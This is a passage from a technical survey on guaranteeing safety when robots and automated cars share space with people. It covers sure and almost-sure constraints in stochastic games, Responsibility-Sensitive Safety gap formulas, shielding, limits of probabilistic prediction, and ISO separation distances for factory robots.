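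Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, study this gap in games that combine chance with an unrestricted opponent. In their example, the controller may make repeated attempts, each with a ½ chance of success, but must eventually stop. With N attempts it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, so it can meet any target below 1 but never 1 itself. If the opponent offers a direct route instead, one attempt is enough to reach 1. An engineer can therefore know the best value without knowing whether any controller attains it. For a broad class of conditions on endless runs, they prove that deciding whether a controller can attain the best value is harder than checking whether one can meet a given target, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different are equal. An engineer is thus better off asking for "at most 3.3 minutes on average"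 than for "the best average".

The same example shows why "with probability 1" and "with probability as close to 1 as you like" can differ. Suppose the robot must deliver in every run and should use the cell rather than the detour. With enough checks, it can make the probability of using the cell 99.9% or higher, but not 100%, because it must take the detour at some point if the cell stays occupied. For a single controller facing only chance, the two probability requirements often coincide when nothing has to hold in every run. Gaba (2026) proves in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that they differ once a second requirement has to hold in every run.

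Gaba uses a stricter version of the mean payoff, called the *window* mean payoff. An ordinary long-run average allows bad stretches of any length, provided that good ones make up for them later. The window version requires that, after some initial period, the average from any point onwards reaches the threshold within a fixed number of steps. A factory could use it to require an acceptable delivery rate within every hour rather than over the robot's lifetime. The controller must meet a lower threshold in every run and a higher one either with probability 1 or with probability close to 1. For a fixed window, an algorithm can decide whether such a controller exists, in either case, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the window. But in the close-to-1 case, the controller may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states, because it may have to retry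 a very unlikely success many times before giving up.

*Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) also aims for a high expected value, but lets the engineer choose how strongly to guarantee the lower threshold. The threshold can hold on every run, with probability 1, or with a chosen probability p. When it must hold on every run, the paper's strategies get as close as desired to the best expected value. Under the two weaker guarantees, they attain it. But the weaker guarantees rely on the stated probabilities, so a wrong model of the worker could invalidate the guarantee as well as the average.

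Suppose that a robot makes deliveries for ever, that every parcel must arrive in every possible run, and that with probability 1 the robot should use the detour only finitely many times. If it always allows five checks, it takes the detour on one delivery in 3,125, and so infinitely often. If it instead allows n checks on the nth delivery, the probability of a detour on that delivery is 0.2ⁿ. The expected total number of detours is then 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25, so with probability 1 they eventually stop. But the robot has to count its deliveries without end, which no finite memory can do.

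Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, construct strategies of this kind for games with both chance and an unrestricted opponent. Their controller normally follows a strategy that meets both conditions with probability 1. It can switch to one that guarantees the first condition in every run, but does so rarely enough that the second condition still holds with probability 1. The earlier algorithm checked each of the opponent's simple strategies, and could determine that a winning strategy existed without constructing it.

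Their opponent remains free to act in any way, so only the events left to chance need probabilities, as with the emergency brake. The exact values of those probabilities do not affect the results. Bruyère and colleagues need a distribution for the opponent because they ask for a good average, and how soon a robot usually crosses the cell depends on what the worker usually does.

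## Cars among people: assuming responsible behaviour or predicting it

The delivery robot could lock the shared cell before crossing it, so a wrong guess about the worker only caused a delay. A car cannot lock the road against the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it. They are all operators in the safety game, and some of their actions could kill someone within seconds.

No car in traffic can be guaranteed safe if the people around it may do anything at all. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car on a motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle cannot avoid a collision. It could prevent this only by never being surrounded, which happens all the time in ordinary traffic on a road with several lanes. Forbidding such positions,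 they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

### The distance to the car ahead

In some situations a car can protect itself against anything another driver does, but the protection takes up a lot of road. The simplest case is a car following another in a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, call the gap between the two cars safe if the follower can still stop in time after the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows. The smallest safe gap is

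d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the follower's speed, w is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the follower's response time. During that time the follower might still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the car ahead covers while it brakes.

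Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². During the response time the follower covers 30 + 1 = 31 m and reaches 32 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 32²/8 = 128 m, so it needs 159 m in all. How much of this has to be empty road depends on B:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Distance it covers while stopping | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
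|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (it may stop dead) | 0 m | 159 m | 5.3 | 660 |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 103 m | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | 46.5 m | 1.6 | 2,100 |

The last column is for cars 5 m long that keep exactly the required gap. Without a limit on braking, the lane carries less than a third of the traffic in the last row. Other drivers would also keep moving into a gap of 159 m, and the follower would have to drop back each time.

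Setting a limit B turns the guarantee into a *bounded worst case*, which covers every behaviour within the limit. The guarantee at the assembly bench was also bounded, but there the engineer could give the worker a rule to follow. Nobody can give such a rule to the driver of the car ahead, so the limit is an assumption about how people already drive.

If the car ahead brakes harder than assumed, the crash can be severe. If the follower keeps a gap of 46.5 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the follower hits it at about 21 m/s, or 76 km/h. Even if the car ahead brakes at only 4.1 m/s², the follower hits it at nearly 5 m/s. These figures are for a follower that brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum the formula requires. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², the follower would stop with almost 8 m to spare, so a broken assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't make a crash certain.

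### From one gap to a set of rules

The formula belongs to a larger model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. It is an attempt to make precise the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way unless others give it.
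4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

Under the first rule, the situation is *dangerous* as soon as the gap falls below d. The follower must then make a *proper response*. For the response time ρ it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the follower never hits the car ahead is by induction over time. The follower begins with a safe gap, and the cars cannot collide while the gap stays safe. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the definition of d ensures that the proper response ends in a safe gap or at a standstill, without a collision.

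In heavier traffic, a car can work out the proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits. This is fast to compute, but it works only if the rules never conflict. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to both accelerate and brake, and the proof would have to treat all the cars together. RSS therefore makes each driver responsible for the gap in front and leaves the gap behind to the following driver.

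The rules must also allow useful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject interpreting "be careful" as a requirement never to affect anyone else, because a car that changed lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust would block traffic in most countries. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between permitted assertive driving and prohibited aggressive driving, and points out that different societies may draw it in different places.

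A manufacturer can add these rules to an existing driving program. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the ordinary program drives while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes too small, a simpler backup controller carries out the proper response and returns control once the gap is safe by some margin. This is a shield like the one for drone operators, but it overrides a program instead of a person.

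### Who decides what is reasonable

A follower cannot know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake, and no calculation can determine how hard its driver may be expected to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, b is the hardest *comfortable* braking and B is the hardest *emergency* braking. The middle row of the table follows this pattern in assuming that the car ahead may brake much harder than the follower does.

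The engineers' association IEEE has published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, with a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in an initial set of driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move, and they should help an automated car drive safely without restricting it more than necessary.

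A developer who knows which quantities to limit still has to choose values for them. IEEE (2024) therefore added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on finding values that suit the situation, updating them as it changes, and validating them by analysing the safety model's output. IEEE's working group warns that following the practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer still has to justify a choice such as the one between 103 m and 46.5 m.

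### A driver who avoids accidents when able to

RSS needs a separate definition of acceptable driving for each kind of situation. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, consider this too much work for robots on open roads, and they ask the engineer a narrower question: what will a responsible person do in an emergency? They make three assumptions:

(i) The human regards a collision as infinitely bad. If some course of action keeps them safe against everything they expect from the robot, they take such a course.

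(ii) The human always allows for the possibility that the robot takes its *backup action*, for example braking gradually in a straight line.

(iii) If the human cannot guarantee their own safety, they take some action from a known set, for example braking at or above a certain rate while steering within certain limits.

A robot controller is *safe modulo fault* if, from any allowed starting state, the robot never collides with a human who satisfies these assumptions. In the driving example, both cars start at rest. Within the assumptions, the human may have any aims and drive in any style. "Fault" marks the cases that the guarantee leaves out, and Inala and colleagues stress that it does not mean blame. The engineer remains responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy.

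A shield enforces this property on any driving program. Before each step, it computes what could happen if the robot took the planned action once and then only its backup action, while the human took any sequence of actions from the known set. If every outcome avoids a collision and ends with both cars at rest, the robot takes the planned action. Otherwise it takes its backup action. An exact calculation would be too slow, so the shield computes a somewhat larger set of outcomes, which can make the robot brake unnecessarily but never allows a dangerous action.

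Suppose the robot is about to pull in ahead of a human driver, with both at 20 m/s. Its backup action is to brake at 3 m/s², which stops it in 67 m. If the human brakes at 2 m/s² or more, they need at most 100 m to stop, so the robot may pull in if the gap is at least 33 m. If the engineer can rely on only 1 m/s², the human may need 200 m, and the gap must be at least 133 m. This calculation assumes the human reacts instantly. Inala and colleagues allow the known set to change over time, so the engineer can instead assume the human continues at 20 m/s for the first second, which adds 20 m to each gap.

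The proof has two cases, depending on whether a human can still guarantee their own safety. If they can, then by the first assumption they do, and the robot's backup action will not surprise them. If they cannot, they take an action from the known set, and the shield has already checked every action in that set.

### The shield with simulated and real drivers

Inala and colleagues tested three controllers in a simulator on merging, crossing a junction and turning left across oncoming traffic. An aggressive controller headed straight for its goal and ignored the human. A predictive planner avoided collisions by assuming the human would keep the same speed and direction. The third was the aggressive controller with the shield. The robot's backup action was to brake at a rate of 1 in the simulator's units, and the known set for the human contained every braking rate from 0.5 to 1, with up to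 18 degrees of steering to either side.

| Controller | Simulated humans (100 simulations) | Real humans (18 people at a keyboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Very often unsafe | Fastest, often unsafe |
| Predictive planner | Unsafe less often; much slower | Safest of the three; slow |
| Aggressive with shield | Always safe; slightly slower than without the shield | Somewhat less safe than the planner; much faster |

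With simulated humans, the shield also worked with other backup actions. In one variant, the robot pulled over to the side of a motorway. In another, it cleared the junction before stopping so that it never blocked traffic.

The shield did less well with real people than the theorem might suggest. Inala and colleagues had tuned it to be as aggressive as it could be while still keeping the simulated humans safe, and they say more cautious settings would have protected the real ones. If the theorem and the program are correct, every collision with the shield on involved a person who did not behave as the theorem assumes, perhaps because they braked too late or too gently. The researchers had asked participants to put safety first but also to try to reach their goal before the robot. People at a keyboard, where nobody can get hurt, probably don't treat a collision as infinitely bad.

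### Predicting what drivers will do

An engineer could avoid such assumptions by recording many drivers and learning what they do. The car would then predict a path for each nearby driver and draw a *tube* around that path, wide enough to contain the real one with probability 1 − δ. If the car stays out of the tube, its risk of colliding with that driver is at most δ, provided the predicted probability is right.

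Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that this method cannot reach the level of safety that roads require. With δ = 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, a car would have a safety failure about every three hours. The equivalent figure for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask for 10⁻⁸ or less, or at most about one failure in 32 years of continuous driving. None of the published methods they reviewed used a value below 0.001.

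They tested the main types of prediction on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. For each test piece, they looked for training pieces with similar surrounding traffic in which the car stayed within two feet of the test car's path for the first two seconds. They then compared the predicted spread of paths with what the test drivers did next.

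The test conditions made prediction easier. Every test situation had close matches in the training data. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models the lane each driver was heading for, which a real car would have to guess. Predictions had to be right for only two seconds at a time, because a real car keeps updating its plan.

The most common models assume that drivers deviate from the expected path according to a bell curve. This was roughly right down to δ = 0.01. For rarer events, the predicted frequencies could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and a mixture of up to four bell curves was no better. The tubes also became too wide to be useful. Because drivers do occasionally swerve, the tubes spread into the neighbouring lanes at about δ = 10⁻⁷, and other cars could then hardly drive alongside. A car that guards against such rare events is almost as cautious as one that guards against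 the worst case.

Another method assumes no particular curve and draws the tube so that a fraction δ of the recorded paths lies outside it. It did much better than the bell curve for δ above 0.1, but became unreliable for small δ because few or no recorded paths lay outside the tube. The smallest δ for which it was accurate shrank in proportion to the amount of data. If this trend continues, reaching a δ of 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

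### Three hundred million trials without a failure

Even checking a finished prediction takes a great deal of data. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁸, an engineer therefore needs about 3/10⁻⁸ = 300 million trials without a failure. At ten seconds per trial, that is 95 years of continuous driving. One failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required number of trials to about 470 million. Learning a prediction takes far more data than checking one, because the car needs an accurate tube for every kind of situation it meets.

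The same formula applies to the shield experiments. If 100 simulations of a task all end safely, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Even if all 18 people had finished without a collision, the true collision rate could still have been 15%.

Successive ten-second stretches of one person's driving are also not independent. A failure rate pooled across drivers can hide a few careless ones, as it hid the careless workers beside the parcel robot.

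Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a similar argument against proving safety by mileage. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and the 95% bound would triple that. The test would have to start again after every change to the software, because other drivers react to how the car behaves. Once in 100 million times, a new version might do something odd that confuses people and causes a crash. A simulator that matched reality perfectly for the old version could still miss this, because nobody had seen how people respond to the new behaviour. A distribution of human behaviour therefore describes how people behave around one controller.

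Engineers often meet strict targets by combining parts that fail independently. Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 uses would then fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that this does not work for predicting people, because the prediction modules would not be independent. If a driver does something nobody expected, two predictions of that driver will probably both be wrong.

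Their case is strong, but a car that relies on predictions may crash less often than its predictions fail, because a driver who leaves the predicted tube may swerve away from the car, or the car may still have time to brake. The figure of trillions of kilometres comes from extending a trend far beyond the data, though a general result in learning theory supports the extrapolation, since the data needed to learn such a tube grow at least in proportion to 1/δ. Knowledge from outside the data could reduce the amount needed, and Cheng and colleagues recommend using it. They propose *contracts* such as "a driver does not pretend to let someone merge and then speed up to hit them", with learned predictions filling in the details.

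### Changing the assumption during the drive

A fixed limit on the human behaviour a car assumes makes it too cautious with some drivers and too trusting of others. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lets the car adjust the limit to the driver it meets. The method starts from the full worst case, the set of states from which the human could force a collision within two seconds whatever the car did. This set is again the attractor of the safety game, for continuous motion and with a time limit. When the car reaches the edge of the set, a safety controller overrides the planner.

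To shrink this set, the robot models the other driver as someone who reacts sensibly to it, either as a *follower*, who makes room, or as a *leader*, who expects the robot to make room. It discards every path for the human driver whose probability in the model is 0.001 or less, and guards against the full range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths. It also keeps estimating how well the model fits the driver. If the driver acts in ways that are unlikely under the model, the predictions spread out and the range widens again towards everything the other car can physically do.

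Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each combination of driver, road and method. The table gives the average number of time steps on which the safety controller took over:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, adjusted | Motorway, full worst case | Motorway, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
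| Distracted, does not react | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these tests ended in a collision. With a driver who fits the model, the adjusted version intervened 80% less often at the roundabout. With a distracted driver, it was almost as cautious as the full worst-case version, as intended. When the researchers removed the estimate of how well the model fits, the robot kept relying on the model even with the distracted driver, and 25% of the interactions ended in a collision. When they kept the estimate but used a model in which people ignore the robot, it intervened on 24.7 steps even with a cooperative driver, so the adjustment had no benefit.

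They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. The adjusted set was much smaller than the full one, and the drivers entered it less often. The drivers still entered it sometimes, so people accept situations in which even the adjusted controller would have intervened.

With this adjustment, the robot may enter states that the full worst case forbids while it assumes a narrower range of driver behaviour. If the driver then behaves unexpectedly, the robot goes back to avoiding the full unsafe set, but it may already be inside that set, where by definition the human can force a collision. Widening the assumption then makes the robot brake or swerve, but it does not restore the guarantee. Testing with 20 simulations is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

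A long period of cooperation can also delay the change. Suppose the robot estimates odds of 999 to 1 that the driver is attentive, then observes behaviour that is 20 times more likely from a distracted driver. The probability that the driver is distracted rises to only 2%. A second such observation raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%. At 30 m/s, the car travels 30 metres during each second of waiting for more evidence.

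Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, leave the size of the assumed set to the designer. Their robot predicts a sequence of human actions ŵ and considers only sequences w that satisfy

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ λ

The robot plans for the worst human behaviour within this limit. It gets a first plan by solving a simplified version of the game exactly. It then tries random changes, keeping mainly the human actions that make the outcome worse and the robot actions that make it better. With λ = 0 the robot relies completely on the prediction, and as λ grows its planning approaches the full worst case. The human's behaviour doesn't change λ, so the robot doesn't become more careful around someone who keeps surprising it unless the designer intervenes or the prediction adapts.

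In simulations with one to ten people, a larger λ led to fewer collisions and longer paths. Christie and Losey also ran a study in which 24 people walked around a room to build a Lego tower while a small drone circled to inspect it. With their method, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often than with an existing method that uses only the simplified game. It also completed at least as many circuits, and participants found it safer and more attentive. The study did not vary λ, so it supports the random search more than any particular limit on human behaviour. The search may also miss the worst human action because it stops after a finite time, so the method does not prove safety even within the limit.

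### Blameless and still in a crash

A car that assumes other drivers will behave responsibly can follow every rule and still hit somebody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, and aim for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. But if a child runs into the road in a way nobody foresaw and is hit, the injury is just as bad when the car is not to blame.

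*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) presents the absence of collisions as a mathematical theorem that follows from compliance with the RSS rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof generally needs all traffic participants, not just the automated car, to meet certain constraints. The theorem shows that the rules are consistent with one another, but it offers little assurance on roads where some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones.

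Whether the car is to blame also depends on the numbers someone chose. Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 30 m/s, this time 60 m apart. The car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower responds by braking at 4 m/s² and hits it at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). If the regulator has set B at 8 m/s², the follower was too close and is responsible. If B is 4 m/s², the follower kept more than the required distance, and the car ahead braked harder than anyone had to expect. A lower B clears the follower of blame in more crashes, but it probably also causes more crashes because cars then drive closer together.

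The fifth rule of RSS partly addresses the objection, since it requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. In this example, braking at 5 m/s² would have been enough. A follower that could have braked that hard with nobody close behind, but didn't, would have broken the rule even though its gap was long enough. The rule therefore requires more than staying out of legal trouble, but it guarantees nothing when the car has no safe way to avoid the accident.

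For those cases the engineer needs to know how often people break the assumption and how often a breach ends in a crash. If drivers ahead brake harder than the limit once in every 10,000 km, and one such event in 1,000 leads to a collision, the car will have one such collision every 10 million km. An engineer can estimate the first number from a moderate amount of driving, since a million kilometres would contain about 100 breaches. The second is harder to estimate. Discussing how often safety drivers have to intervene in test cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the difficult, rare cases.

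This has some of the same problems as predicting people, because saying that drivers "surely" obey a contract is a claim about rare events. But the estimate matters less here than in a car that plans around predicted tubes. Once the limit is set, the car keeps its 103 m whether breaches happen every 10,000 km or every 1,000 km. If the estimate is wrong, so is the figure for the remaining risk, and the limit may be poorly chosen, but the guarantee still holds for drivers who stay within the limit.

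The bounded worst case is therefore the better basis for the car's decisions, provided that somebody also counts what happens outside the bounds. A manufacturer that reported only the crashes its cars were responsible for would leave out the cases in which the assumptions failed. A regulator needs to see all the crashes, whoever caused them, to judge whether B is too low.

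## Factory robots: keeping a distance from a worker who might approach

A robot arm on a factory floor has a similar problem to a car following another: it needs time to stop and cannot predict what the person in front of it will do next. Unlike the car, it can usually stop without endangering anybody. *Speed and separation monitoring* relies on this. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down as that person approaches and stops before they could reach it. The worker gets no list of forbidden actions, as at the assembly bench, and may walk up to the robot at any time. This reduces output, because the robot also stops for people who are only passing by.

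The current standard for robot cells is the February 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025). A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, had supplemented the previous edition with more detailed rules for robots that share a workspace with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and report that the new edition incorporates part of the specification. The formulas for the distance between robot and worker are now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard has to follow them.

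### The protective distance

The distance between the worker and the robot must never fall below

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes the six terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sₕ = vₕ · (Tᵣ + Tₛ) | how far the worker gets, at speed vₕ, while the robot reacts (Tᵣ) and brakes (Tₛ) |
| Sᵣ = vᵣ · Tᵣ | how far the robot gets, at speed vᵣ, before it starts to brake |
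| Sₛ | how far the robot gets while braking |
| C | how far a hand or foot can intrude before the sensor detects it |
| Zₕ, Zᵣ | possible errors in the measured positions of the worker and the robot |

If nothing measures the worker's speed, engineers set vₕ to 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in a related standard, ISO 13855. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The paper also gives the intrusion term for a light curtain as 8 · (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 adds 128 mm.

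Suppose a robot beside a bench moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², stopping after 0.5 s in total. In that time, a worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m. The robot covers 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking. With 0.2 m added for intrusion and measurement errors, the protective distance is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 m.

A faster robot needs more room for two reasons. Its own braking distance grows with the square of its speed, and the worker has longer to approach while it brakes:

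| Robot speed | Worker cannot move | Worker walks (1.6 m/s) | Worker reaches (2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.78 m | 0.90 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 1.30 m | 1.50 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.20 m | 2.64 m | 3.00 m |

This is a bounded worst case, like the limit on how hard the car ahead may brake. It covers every worker who approaches at 1.6 m/s or less, however often and for whatever reason, but not one who runs. At 2 m/s, the worker and the robot would together travel the whole 1.3 m by the time the robot stops, leaving no margin for measurement errors. At 3 m/s, they would collide while the robot was still moving.

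An engineer can shorten the distance by assuming a slower worker. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes the worker moves at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the system's response time of 0.23 s, this shortens the distance by 18 cm, but the guarantee no longer covers a worker who walks at the standard speed.

### A worker who is standing still

Most of the 1.3 m distance at the bench allows for the worker walking towards the robot, but someone assembling parts spends much of the day in one spot. If the sensors also measure the worker's speed and it is zero, the first term becomes zero and the distance falls to 0.5 m.

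That is safe only if the worker cannot start moving during the next half second. A worker who set off at once at 1.6 m/s would meet the robot after about 0.2 s, when it had barely begun to brake. Measuring again a moment later doesn't help, because by then the robot is too close to stop in time.

The same gamble appears when the robot adjusts its speed instead of its distance. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), the robot's highest permitted speed depends on its current distance from the worker and on the worker's velocity towards it. If the robot brakes at a constant rate a and C stands for all the allowances together, solving the formula for the robot's speed gives

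v_max = √(vₕ² + (a·Tᵣ)² + 2a·(S − C)) − a·Tᵣ − vₕ

At 1 m from the worker, the bench robot may move at 0.72 m/s if the worker might be walking towards it, and at 1.77 m/s if the worker is certain to stay still. The higher speed depends on the worker staying still until the robot has stopped, but a speed sensor can establish only that the worker is still now.

An engineer could instead assume a limit on how quickly a person can start moving. If a worker at rest accelerates by at most 2 m/s², they cover at most 0.25 m in half a second, and the protective distance is 0.75 m. If the limit is 4 m/s² up to a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, they cover at most 0.48 m in the same time, and the distance is 0.98 m. Both distances are considerably shorter than 1.3 m, and neither assumes that the worker will stay still. But someone has to justify the limit, and it would have to be much higher for an arm than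 for the whole body.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also takes acceleration into account. The robot predicts the smallest distance between itself and the person before it has stopped, assuming that the person's acceleration towards it stays constant. The paper acknowledges that real movements are jerky and relies on the allowance C to cover the difference. If a worker is standing still and not accelerating, the robot predicts that they will stay still, so C has to cover the entire first step. An allowance of a few centimetres would not be enough at the bench, where the step could be a quarter of a metre or more.

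### What the stops cost

A robot with a longer protective distance can move faster, but it stops more often. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues studied this trade-off in two working factories in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). Each robot cell had a laser scanner that monitored two zones on the floor. The robot stopped when somebody entered the inner *protective field* and slowed in proportion to distance when somebody was in the outer *warning field*.

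Engineers normally fix these zones when they install a cell, before anyone knows how many people will walk past. Bajrami and colleagues mounted a camera in each cell and recorded for several shifts where people went, and whether they were working at the cell or only passing. A program then replayed the recorded movements against every protective field that the layout allowed and counted the stops each would have caused. It recommended the field with the smallest loss:

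loss = (cost of a stop) · (rate of stops) + (cost of slow running) · (1 − v/v₀)

Here v is the highest speed that the distance formula allows with that field, and v₀ is the robot's normal speed.

At the bench, shrinking the field from 1.3 m to 1 m would require slowing the robot from 1 m/s to 0.72 m/s. If the slower movement added 8 minutes to every hour's work and each stop and restart took 15 seconds, the smaller field would save time only if it avoided more than 32 stops an hour. That many stops would be a lot for a cell in a quiet corner, but perhaps not for one beside a main aisle.

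The recorded habits affect only the choice among fields that all satisfy the formula for a worker walking at 1.6 m/s, much as observation could help choose among safe guidelines at the assembly bench. If next month's workers behave differently, the robot may stop more often than predicted, but it will still stop in time. Shrinking the field where people seldom go, without also slowing the robot, would make the worker's safety depend on the recorded frequencies. A safety engineer also reviewed each recommendation before anyone changed the cell, and the companies would not have allowed the camera otherwise.

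In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Across the two cells, productivity rose by 9% on average. The paper omits the underlying data because of non-disclosure agreements, so readers cannot check how much of the 9% came from the new fields. Two cells are also too few to say what other factories would gain.

Bajrami and colleagues cite larger gains from laboratory tests by Scalera and colleagues, in which the robot continuously recalculated its safety zones while moving. Total task time fell by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones under ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with another adaptive method. The tests assumed that the human's position was known and used standard movements instead of real production tasks. A factory would also have to replace or modify the robot's controller, which the camera method does not require.

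Even a proven gain may not persuade a company to change a cell. Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two firms. Companies worried about data protection and did not want to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, since any change requires a new risk assessment. They also cite an earlier survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a running cell. A cautious distance chosen at the start can therefore stay in place for years, even if it is costly.

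### From a list of hazards to a controller

When a worker comes close, a robot can stop, limit its force so that a touch does no harm, or let the worker guide it by hand. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) presents a method that chooses among such responses automatically, starting from the list of hazards that a factory has to draw up anyway.

The example comes from a British manufacturer. A worker puts a metal part on a workbench, and a robot arm carries it to a spot welder and brings it back after welding. A light barrier detects an arm reaching across the bench, and a laser range finder detects a person who walks into the cell. In the original cell, either sensor could trigger an emergency stop. The hazards include the worker and the robot using the bench at the same time, the worker entering the cell while the machines are active, and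 the worker standing close to the welder during a weld.

*YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes the software that turns this list into a model. Each hazard can be inactive, active or mitigated, or it can lead to an accident. For each hazard, the engineer lists possible responses and scores them for how much they disrupt production and how much they annoy the worker. The engineer also ranks the robot's operating modes by risk. The controller may respond to a hazard only by moving to a mode that is no riskier than the current one, so a response to a second hazard cannot restart a robot that has stopped because of the first.

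The result is a Markov decision process in which the worker's mistakes have fixed probabilities, as in the drone study. In the YAP model, the worker decides to enter the cell in 90% of cases when entry is permitted and in 20% of cases when it is not. The range finder misses 5% of entries. If the worker then leaves the welding area while the hazard is undetected or unaddressed, there is a 5% chance of an accident.

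An existing program, PRISM, searches this model for the best controller. The engineer can ask, for example, for

the highest expected productivity, subject to expected severity ≤ s and expected risk ≤ r

or for the least nuisance to the worker over a given period. The search does not look for a controller that prevents every accident. With a sensor that sometimes misses people, no such controller may exist. PRISM can then check further properties, such as whether the controller deals with every hazard it detects and lets the work resume afterwards.

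### What the worker's freedom means in this model

In the first version of the method, some of the worker's decisions had no probabilities. The search chose these along with the controller's decisions, so it could select whichever human choices suited its objective. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that the resulting controller is safe only relative to those choices. They argue that trained workers make mistakes but do not act maliciously.

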